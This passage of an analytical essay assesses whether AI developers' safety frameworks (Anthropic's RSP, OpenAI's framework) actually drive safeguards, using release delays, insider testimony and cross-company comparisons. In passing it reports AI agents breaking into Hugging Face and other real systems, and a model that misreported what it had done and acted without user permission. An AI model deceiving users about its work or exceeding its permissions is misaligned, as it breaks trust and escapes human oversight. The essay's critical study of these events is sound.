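The public will see very little of what developers report. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center has a portal where companies and members of the public can submit reports confidentially, and these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Normally every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks of using their own models internally, and these summaries are exempt too.

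Anthropic's share prospectus cites the recent security incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts on its own, according to the Hindustan Times. The prospectus also warns that the company's insurance "may be insufficient", as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which suggests that insurers can't be the main source of pressure to protect against the worst accidents. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, which could produce internal documents.

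OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only in part. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says they were asked to cover 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the warning in late May. The investigators also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or how well it responded, which would have been the most useful parts for working out why it later spent more on safeguards.

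California's Office of Emergency Services will start publishing annual summaries in 2027. They will cover only the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed and will not name companies. Unless the office changes its position on the threshold, the summaries will not include the Hugging Face attack.

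## The timing of model releases and safeguards

Model launches are public, unlike security breaches, which a developer can keep quiet for months. Outsiders know when a model became available and usually know when the developer announced its protections, so they can check which came first. If a safety framework is binding, the developer should either delay a model that needs stronger protections until they are ready, or launch it on schedule with them in place because staff knew about the requirement and prepared for it.

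### Four patterns

| Pattern | If the framework drove the work | Another way to get the same dates |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards first | Staff prepared early, or the company held the model back | The model was late for other reasons |
| Same day | Staff worked to a deadline | The company decided that whatever it had ready was enough |
| Model first | The company discovered the danger only after launch | The requirement didn't bind |
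| Requirement changed | The old rule was unclear, and the company fixed it | The old rule would have delayed the launch |

One model can fit several patterns. Staff, partners and the public usually get it at different times, and security and safeguards have separate requirements.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic hadn't announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell whether it delayed the release until the safeguards were ready.

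Anthropic had said in October 2024 that its teams were already building the safeguards. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it decided to give its next top model the stronger protections even if tests had not shown that they were necessary. It said it wanted to be ready before the protections might be required and expected to need practice in refining them. This early preparation is consistent with taking the requirement seriously.

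Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic called the activation of stronger protections for Opus 4 a precaution, but the policy required it once the model's test results came back unclear.

Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without ASL-3 protections, because its test results hadn't come close to the threshold. If the company had built the filters mainly for publicity, it would probably have put them on both models. The difference suggests that Anthropic used its policy's thresholds to decide which model got the filters. But the filters used computing power and annoyed some customers, so a company without a policy might also have limited them to its most capable model.

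The dates look worse for the security standard than for the filters. The revision that removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch. Anthropic described the revision as minor, and may have made it to settle a disagreement among its staff about what the standard required. It may also have realised that it couldn't meet the old wording by launch day. The security standard therefore fits the same-day pattern, as the filters do, but also the pattern of a changed requirement.

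Failing to meet the ASL-3 requirements might not have stopped the launch either. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't implement immediately, version 2.2 of the policy required the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". That left room for temporary measures, so the threat of a delay was probably weaker than the policy's supporters and critics tend to assume.

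### Why the cost of a delay matters

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice delayed releasing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. It was the company's first in years. In June, Sam Altman said the researchers had done something unexpected and impressive that needed more time. In July, he said the company needed to run more safety tests because it couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, less than four weeks after the second delay was announced.

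OpenAI's July explanation for the delay makes sense, but the company lost little revenue by waiting, since it was going to give the model away. A company that only wanted to look careful could easily have done the same. OpenAI had also already delayed the model in June, for reasons unrelated to safety.

A delay is stronger evidence that a developer's framework is binding when it costs the developer more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer with a binding framework has a 50% chance of having to delay a model, whatever the cost. A developer that only cares about its image might announce a free delay 40% of the time but accept one that costs a billion dollars only 5% of the time. A reader who initially sees a 50% chance that the framework is binding should move to about 56% after a free delay and about 91% after a billion-dollar one.

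Those figures compare a binding framework only with a desire for good publicity. A developer that fears causing a disaster might accept the costly delay 40% of the time without any framework. Compared with that explanation, even a billion-dollar delay would raise the reader's probability that the framework is binding to only 56%.

The publicly known cases vary a great deal in cost, and developers seldom cite their frameworks when they explain them.

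| What the developer held back | Stated reason | Did it cite its framework? | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | More safety tests | Not when it announced the delay | Small, since the model was free |
| General release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, February to June 2026 | Safeguards against hacking too weak | Apparently not | Much of a lead of several months |
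| Some internal work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | New security controls | Yes | Unclear |
| Some OpenAI training, August and September 2026 | More safeguards after its agents broke into other systems | Partly, in August | At least two weeks of some training |
| Some Anthropic training and hacking tests, summer 2026 | Similar break-ins | Apparently not | Several weeks of that work |
| A Muse model from Meta, by September 2026 | Safety and security | Apparently not | Unknown |
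| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Dishonesty and acting without permission | Apparently not | A launch planned for October |
| Anthropic's next big training run, November 2026 to January 2027 | Security of the weights, and alignment | Apparently not | At least six weeks |
| General release of some newer Anthropic models, November 2026 | Safeguards against misuse too weak | Apparently not | Unknown |

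### Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, but until June only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record on X in October. He said that by waiting for stronger safeguards against hacking, Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

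Anthropic gave much the same reason at the time. According to Askayo's blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), the company said that nobody, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough for a broad release. It also said that about 50 partners, who received Mythos Preview before such safeguards existed, had used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws.

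The Mythos delay is the longest release delay Anthropic has described, and it concerned a danger for which the RSP had no threshold. In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic had promised to study models' hacking abilities and consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with advanced hacking abilities. It did something close to this with Mythos, so the policy may have given staff the idea. But the policy didn't require them to wait, and Anthropic had replaced version 2.2 by the end of February. Like the cyber filters, the delay therefore raises doubt about whether Anthropic needed a requirement to build its ASL-3 filters.

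Anthropic may also have given up less by delaying than Amodei suggests. Since it is usually short of computing power, it might not have been able to serve a large new model to everyone in February. Withholding a model because it is dangerous also advertises how capable it is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that Amodei acknowledged people could suggest ulterior motives for each decision he listed. Mowshowitz thinks other legitimate considerations compelled several of these decisions, partly in ways the public can't see, but he doesn't believe there were nefarious schemes.

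The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 under US export restrictions also makes the dates harder to interpret. Anthropic had such models in February and customers could use them reliably from July, but the government was responsible for the last few weeks of that five-month gap. The dates alone could therefore lead a reader to overestimate Anthropic's caution.

### OpenAI's two Astra models

GPT-6 Astra is the best example of a developer citing its framework as the reason for a delay. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for hacking. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the critical level, and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests,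 and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

OpenAI's framework calls for protections during the development of critical models as well as at launch, so one would expect OpenAI to halt internal work if the framework was binding. But less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. It also paused some training for two weeks that month and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It might have done all of this in response to the attack, even without a framework. OpenAI also did not say when it had originally meant to release Astra. It launched the model less than four weeks after announcing the halt, which could mean that staff had most of the controls ready or that the new requirements were easy to meet.

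OpenAI's framework seems to have had less to do with the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had become more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done. It had also become more likely to proceed with tasks without asking the user, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

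These faults could have led OpenAI to cancel the launch for commercial reasons alone. A business whose files the model had changed without permission would complain and might switch to a competitor. OpenAI also had a flagship model less than a month old to sell in the meantime. But Zeff reports that GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave something up by cancelling it.

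The Associated Press said the launch was delayed, while the Journal said OpenAI was scrapping it and would work on the safety of future models instead. If the Journal is right, this case fits none of the four patterns, because OpenAI is not holding the model back until safeguards are ready.

The timing could also have helped OpenAI politically. Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's developer conference. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Looking cautious was useful that week, although a new model would also have been well received at the conference.

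Meta's delay has even clearer publicity value. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. The delay may have been sincere, but he mentioned it when it supported his argument. Around then, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had broken into real systems during tests, which could explain the delay without reference to its framework.

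### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying on 30 November that Anthropic had decided to "require a higher standard of alignment and security" for the next generation than it had at the time. He said the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had caused it.

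This closely resembles the rule METR described in 2023, that a developer should stop building more dangerous models until its security catches up. But in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its binding promise to pause, though it clarified in April that it could still pause development when its RSP didn't require it. Amodei doesn't mention the RSP in that passage. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, has criticised the company for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop on its own. Anthropic could answer that it has now done so without a commitment, but that would weaken its claim that it built protections in time because of the old requirement.

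A rough estimate of the cost is:

lost revenue = extra weekly revenue from the new model × weeks of delay

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would have added 10% to revenue, a six-week delay would cost about $780 million. The loss of competitive position might matter more, because Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

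Postponing a training run could cost much less than it appears. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some, but not all, of the lost time. The postponement may also free chips for paying customers.

Anthropic has at least used the delay for security work. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that dozens of people had moved from teams that train and run models to security, alignment and monitoring, and that the company was moving well over 100 people toward this work. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive weights. However, if the run was late for a technical reason, such as a shortage of chips, Anthropic could have temporarily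 reassigned the waiting staff with little disruption.

The sharpest criticism of the pause is that nobody outside Anthropic can check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. The critic still believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

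According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. Five weeks later, Amodei told the public that the delay was also meant to improve the model's alignment. Both reasons may be true, but the one given to investors is more commercial, since any company would want to protect its intellectual property, whatever it thought about catastrophic risks.

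Anthropic warned the same investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals. Yet Tech Trenches notes that the shares rose about 7% on the day of Amodei's essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have been unrelated to the delay, but investors evidently weren't alarmed by it.

Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some newer models because, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, safeguards aren't yet strong enough to prevent misuse. The company doesn't appear to have said which models these are or when it had planned to release them. It did release updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the hold didn't stop all new releases at a commercially important time.

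### Launches that didn't wait

Developers have also shortened safety work to fit a launch. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months previously. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Even if so, a few days leave little time to fix any problems the tests reveal. OpenAI's framework, in place since December 2023, evidently didn't ensure a longer testing period.

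In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests, and said the model wasn't at the frontier. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental, although the public could use the model.

A company can finish its tests before a release and publish the results afterwards, so a late document doesn't prove that the safeguards were late. But a framework is supposed to make a company assess a model before releasing it, and outsiders can't check whether it did without the document. These cases are evidence that companies sometimes let the launch date determine how much safety work they do, instead of launching when the work is finished.

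News of shortened safety tests has probably reached the public less reliably than news of delayed releases. A company that holds a model back for safety has reason to say so, while the Financial Times had to rely on people who knew about the shorter tests to report on them. A list of known delays and shortcuts will therefore tend to make developers look more careful than they are.

### When a model launches on time

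Opus 4 would have launched on schedule if Anthropic's requirements were demanding and its staff prepared well, or if the requirements were so loose that the company could meet them without trying. An on-time launch is therefore poor evidence of how demanding the requirements were, and a framework that worked perfectly might never visibly delay a release.

The history of the requirement can help distinguish between these explanations. Preparation is more likely if the company published a demanding rule well in advance, started work early, kept the rule unchanged and let outsiders attack the finished safeguards. The ASL-3 filters meet these criteria fairly well, since people spent thousands of hours attacking early versions before the launch. The ASL-3 security standard meets them poorly, because Anthropic loosened it in the eight days before the launch and published no independent test of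 the finished controls.

An on-time launch by Anthropic has been even less informative since February 2026, because the company no longer promises to stop in every case where its protections fall short. Outsiders would learn more if they knew the dates Anthropic had planned. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic could give these evaluators its planned training and launch dates and the protections it expects to have ready by then, and let them publish this information after each launch.

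## Testimony from current and former employees

Launch dates show when Anthropic's filters were ready, but not why the company started building them. At a meeting in 2024, staff presumably disagreed over whether to assign more engineers to the filters or to a product. Only the people at that meeting know whether the decision turned on the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a customer or the fear of spies.

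Current and former employees have said a lot publicly since 2024, some of it under oath, mostly about how much their employers invested in security and safeguards. Hardly anyone except Karnofsky has said whether a safety framework changed that investment.

### What a false statement would cost

In September 2024, a US Senate subcommittee heard four people who had worked at large AI companies or helped to govern one. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, first had them swear to tell the truth (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something important commits a crime. Someone who signs a false public statement is unlikely to face prosecution, but former colleagues can contradict it and the company may sue. People who give interviews face similar risks, although they choose their words less carefully. An anonymous source risks the least, because only the journalist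 knows who they are.

An oath adds more credibility to factual claims than to opinions. A prosecutor could check whether an engineer had access to a server, but could hardly prove that a witness lied by calling security a low priority. Sworn testimony can also rest on second-hand information. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, drew her examples from press reports because she owed the company confidentiality.

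Lawsuits test witnesses harder than Senate hearings do because opposing lawyers can question them. Insiders, including Ilya Sutskever in an October 2025 deposition, also testified under oath in Musk v. OpenAI, the lawsuit over whether OpenAI abandoned its founding purpose as a non-profit. But that dispute is about OpenAI's structure and leaders, so the lawyers had little reason to ask who could access the model weights or what the security team had requested but not received.

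### Two accounts of OpenAI's security

William Saunders worked as a researcher at OpenAI for three years and resigned in February 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told senators that OpenAI had not prioritized internal security. He said that for long periods, weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Few insiders have spoken so specifically about the protection of model weights, and many engineers were in a position to contradict him if he was wrong.

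The reason he gave, according to Hendrix's transcript, was that OpenAI wanted to maintain "research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that would slow researchers down or make extra work for them. Anthropic had warned that ASL-3 security would burden its own staff in the same way. If Anthropic accepted that burden and OpenAI did not, the RSP might explain the difference, but so might the people each company hired.

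Saunders can't say much about what OpenAI's own framework did, because the company adopted it in December 2023, two months before he left. His testimony would be more useful alongside that of a colleague who stayed until 2025 and could say whether and when the weaknesses disappeared.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 account of raising those concerns while he was a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team. He wrote a memo calling the company's defences against foreign theft of model weights and other secrets "egregiously insufficient", and the colleagues and leaders who read it mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident at OpenAI, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, the leaders were unhappy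 with him, and he received a formal warning. OpenAI fired him months later, after he had shared a planning document with outside researchers. He says the company told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned again.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that his concerns "did not lead to his separation". TheBlaze quotes more of her statement, in which she disputed his description of OpenAI's security and said the company had dealt with the 2023 breach before he joined.

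The dates in the two accounts are hard to reconcile. Aschenbrenner says the incident happened after he wrote his memo, so if OpenAI is right about when he joined, it can't have been the early 2023 breach. His interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports OpenAI on that point, since it places him on the Superalignment team from its start in July 2023. Either OpenAI had a second serious incident that nobody has described publicly, or somebody has the order of events wrong.

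If Aschenbrenner's account is broadly right, security can get a board's attention without a framework. He says he wrote a memo, an incident followed, and the board started asking questions. He doesn't say whether OpenAI then spent more on security.

### Computing power and launch dates

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and had been Saunders's manager, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to The Decoder, he also said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had at times struggled to get computing power. In reply, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. This gives Leike's account some support, since executives seldom gain by agreeing with a critic who has just quit, but Altman conceded nothing specific.

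Saunders told the senators that the team's leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources, and Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had decided not to keep its 20% compute pledge. These statements may not independently confirm what Fortune's anonymous sources had said, because Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Leike all worked on the same team, some of them may have been among those sources, and Aschenbrenner referred to the press reports. The pledge was also only for research. Leike addressed security and safeguards more directly in his resignation posts, where he listed security and monitoring among the things that deserved much more of OpenAI's effort.

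The sworn testimony on safeguards is mostly about deadlines. Saunders said that OpenAI would start telling customers when a product would ship, and that the date and office politics then determined how much safety work got done. Under a binding framework, the safety work should determine the date. Toner said that Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board that it shared with OpenAI. The board was an early internal process rather than a safety framework, but it was meant to hold up launches in much the same way, and it did not hold up this one.

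Toner was also the only witness at the hearing to assess OpenAI's framework at any length. She liked the idea but noted that people had raised concerns about how well the company could comply with it, and that OpenAI had reassigned the expert who ran the team responsible. Both points were secondhand, since she had left the board the month before OpenAI adopted the framework.

Two other witnesses said that working on prevention can hold back an employee's career, a problem that a framework might solve. David Evan Harris, who worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, recalled an acquaintance who avoided such teams because success meant that nothing happened, which left nothing to put in a performance review. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, said that people who worked on prevention got promoted more slowly for the same reason. Her solution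 was to turn the work into something a team could launch. She and her colleagues introduced model cards, documents that describe a model's intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people.

Karnofsky describes the RSP as working similarly, by giving staff a visible goal that managers would remember at review time. Harris and Mitchell had worked on problems such as disinformation and bias, and they weren't talking about frameworks. Their experience that such work tends to lose out when nobody can see it makes his explanation more believable, but it doesn't show that the RSP changed this at Anthropic.

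### Departures from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team and was the first author of *Constitutional Classifiers*, which ties the company's filters to its Responsible Scaling Policy in a footnote. He resigned on 9 February 2026, two weeks before Anthropic replaced that policy, and published his letter to colleagues.

Sharma's letter is hard to use as evidence. He counted getting defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism into production among his achievements, but he also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it was to act on one's values. He said people there faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He gave no example, so the pressure could have been about the filters, the coming policy change or something unrelated. Much of the letter concerned the state of the world more generally. Anthropic pointed out that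 he had not been in charge of its safeguards as a whole.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 got far more attention, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and neither company immediately responded to the report. Coxon had divided three years between the two companies and had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, although the headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) attributes his alarm to what he saw in three years "at the lab". He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried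 that it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew.

Coxon worked on pretraining and joined Anthropic about a year after it activated ASL-3. He had no obvious reason to know how the company decided on its security budget in 2024, and he doesn't seem to have claimed to know.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger still works there and the statement reflects poorly on his employer, so he very likely believes it. But he and Coxon were discussing whether anybody can safely build systems much smarter than people. Someone could think that Anthropic spends a lot on protecting its model weights and still think that it shouldn't build these systems.

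Aschenbrenner has nearly the opposite view. He told Patel that the United States should build such systems quickly, in partnership with the government, partly because startups "aren't fit to handle WMDs". His complaint about OpenAI's security helps his case for a national project, but it isn't a disguised objection to AI.

### What the statements are about

| Insider | Form of statement | On investment | On the effect of a framework |
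|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI | Signed posts, May 2024 | Too little for safety and preparation | Nothing |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Interview, June 2024 | Security far too weak | Nothing on spending |
| Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security | Interview, 2024 | Began years before ChatGPT | Implies that it didn't start the work |
| Saunders, OpenAI | Sworn, September 2024 | Weak access controls; launch dates limited safety work | No law enforces voluntary ones |
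| Toner, OpenAI's board | Sworn, September 2024 | Real efforts, possibly not enough | Doubts about compliance |
| Sharma, Anthropic | Paper, 2025; letter, 2026 | Proud of the defences, uneasy about pressure | The paper ties the filters to the RSP |
| Coxon, OpenAI and Anthropic | Posts and interview, September 2026 | Had seen no compromise at Anthropic | Nothing |
| Karnofsky, Anthropic | Signed post, February 2026 | Security and safeguards both grew | Strongest for jailbreaks |

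Knight and Saunders could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. A company can start investing in security early and still leave its best models open to hundreds of its own engineers. Knight defended OpenAI's record by saying that the company had taken security seriously long before it had a framework, while Anthropic defended its own record by crediting its framework. Each claim was a natural one for the company to make, which is a reason to be careful with both.

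Aschenbrenner discussed policies like the RSP as a way of noticing danger. He told Patel that they help companies work out what kind of world they are in and prepare for when "the red lights start flashing". He didn't suggest that they were making anyone spend more in the meantime.

A remark made for another purpose can be more useful than a direct claim. In June 2024, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times that it probably wouldn't be very harmful to society if somebody else got hold of the company's latest technology, according to The Star. She was reassuring readers about the risks of current models, four months before Anthropic published its list of planned security measures. If she meant it, the danger of Anthropic's models at the time can't have been the main reason for protecting their weights so heavily. Preparing for the RSP's next level would explain the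 protection, as would commercial self-interest, because a rival could profit from a stolen model that posed no danger to the public.

### The same tests for friends and critics

Readers can assess Karnofsky's defence of the RSP and Saunders's criticism of OpenAI by what each man was in a position to see, what he stood to gain, how specific he is, and whether any document supports his account.

Karnofsky could watch departments argue over the filters in the months before the ASL-3 launch, but he wasn't an employee when the research began. Saunders knew first-hand that he could get around OpenAI's access controls. Because he was a researcher, he may have been guessing about why managers left them that way.

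Both had something to gain. Karnofsky was defending a rewrite he had led. Saunders wanted Congress to regulate AI developers and had already campaigned for a Californian bill. Fortune (2024) reports that he and his former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had written to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's objections "do not seem in good faith". Leike's motives are not simple either, because he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. Aschenbrenner had a dismissal to explain and went on to run an investment fund, worth about $1.5 billion by the time of a profile in Fortune (2025). Investors quoted in the profile admired the foresight of his essays, so a reputation for having been right early was valuable to him. Coxon had the least apparent self-interest, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested and gained nothing obvious except attention.

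Karnofsky names the tasks the filters required and the conflicts between departments, but gives no budgets or dates. Saunders names the models at risk and says roughly how many people could have taken them. He doesn't describe the weaknesses, but doing so would have been irresponsible if OpenAI hadn't fixed them all. Sharma's letter and most of Coxon's posts contain very little that anyone could check.

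Documents support Karnofsky's account of filters, which a footnote in Sharma's paper backs up, better than his account of security. The "concerted effort" he describes on security is hard to see in Anthropic's own figures, which show security's share of staff falling before the ASL-3 launch. Nothing comparable is available for OpenAI, but Saunders's account is at least plausible given Thiergart's estimate that, as of May 2025, most developers had not yet reached the RAND level that covers insiders.

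A witness who concedes a point is also more credible, as Karnofsky was when he doubted his best example. Toner made a concession in the other direction when Senator Josh Hawley read Altman's earlier assurances about testing and monitoring to her and asked whether they were accurate. According to Hendrix, she answered that one could accurately describe OpenAI's activities that way, and that the question was "how much is enough".

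The critics' accounts don't refute Karnofsky's claim that a framework drove investment, because his claim is about Anthropic and the detailed complaints about security and resources all come from people who worked at OpenAI. Nobody who worked on security at Anthropic before May 2025 appears to have said publicly that the RSP made no difference, or that it made a large one.

### Who speaks and who doesn't

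Saunders told the senators that OpenAI asked every departing employee to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and those who signed couldn't mention that the agreement existed. When the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would release former employees from the agreements. For years before that, outsiders could learn almost nothing about former employees' satisfaction from their silence.

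Public testimony about a company can shift from mostly critical to mostly favourable while its security stays the same, because the balance depends on who speaks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people have left a company and 100 of them think it neglected security. If 10% of these critics and 0.5% of the others speak publicly, the public hears about 10 complaints and 4 or 5 favourable accounts, so about two-thirds of the testimony is critical even though only a tenth of the former employees are. If the company threatens people's equity and only 1% of the critics speak, the public hears one complaint and the same 4 or 5 favourable accounts.

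Public testimony overrepresents criticism because people who leave without complaints rarely write resignation letters that get attention, but it also overrepresents praise because current employees have salaries and shares to protect. Nobody knows which bias is stronger, so comparing the number of critics and defenders is pointless. A single detailed account from either side is more useful than a dozen vague ones.

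Even when a company behaves well, confidentiality keeps employees from disclosing the most useful details. In June 2024, Saunders and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Saunders attached to his testimony. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, not to retaliate, and to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. But they also accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and release no more confidential information than necessary. A security engineer who followed the letter's principles could say that a model's weights were badly protected, but probably could not describe the specific weaknesses.

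### Protection for people who report

The letter also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because they focus on illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. California's SB 53 partly fixes this. Since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models may not punish certain employees for reporting a breach of SB 53, or for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, it should also protect a covered employee who reports that such a company is ignoring its own framework.

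The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so a security engineer guarding the weights might qualify, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon probably wouldn't. It applies to reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can investigate or act, but not to talking to a newspaper. An employee who merely thought the security team's budget was too small might not be describing a danger specific enough to count.

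Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and brief officers and directors every quarter. From 2027 the attorney general will publish an annual summary without names. The public may learn roughly how often insiders raise concerns, but little about what those concerns are.

Anthropic and OpenAI had published some of their own rules on raising concerns before the law took effect. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised a way for staff to report violations of the policy anonymously, and said it wouldn't use non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns includes an anonymous hotline. Neither company appears to have disclosed how many reports it has received or what they were about.

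Anthropic could publish some information about internal staff reports without revealing anything that would help a thief. If staff had filed several reports in early 2025 warning that a control would not meet the ASL-3 standard, and engineers had joined the project soon afterwards, that would be good evidence that people inside the company were using the policy to get work done.

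## Comparing developers and the scorecards that rank them

Anthropic's internal records cannot show what the company would have done without its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The closest substitute is a comparison with another developer. If Anthropic's protections improved more after it adopted the RSP than a similar company's did over the same months, the RSP is a plausible cause of the difference.

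### A worked comparison

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In a hypothetical example, Company A adopts a framework and Company B doesn't. An auditor checks both against the same list of 20 security measures one year before A adopts its framework and again one year after.

| | Measures before | Measures after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, with a framework | 6 | 14 | +8 |
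| Company B, without one | 5 | 10 | +5 |

effect of the framework = A's change − B's change = 8 − 5 = 3

B added five measures without a framework, presumably because of customers, attackers and growth, so A's framework can account for only three of the eight measures that A added.

The calculation assumes that A would also have added five measures without its framework. If A's managers adopted the framework because they already cared more about security, A would probably have improved faster than B anyway, which would make the estimate of three too high.

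Imitation leads to the opposite error. Suppose B copied three of its five new measures from A after reading A's framework. B would have added only two on its own, so the framework's true effect on A was six measures. If the RSP encouraged rivals to adopt similar protections, as Anthropic says, a comparison with those rivals will understate the policy's effect on Anthropic.

### Five adoption dates

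| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, full version in August 2025 | 17 and 23 |

OpenAI is the developer most like Anthropic, but it went without a framework for only three months longer, which left little time for a difference in security investment to show. Meta and xAI allow a longer comparison but are less similar to Anthropic. Meta was publicly releasing the weights of its main models, so it had much less reason to protect them from theft. xAI had announced its launch only two months before Anthropic published the RSP, so there is almost no earlier period to measure. By May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3, all five companies had at least a draft framework.

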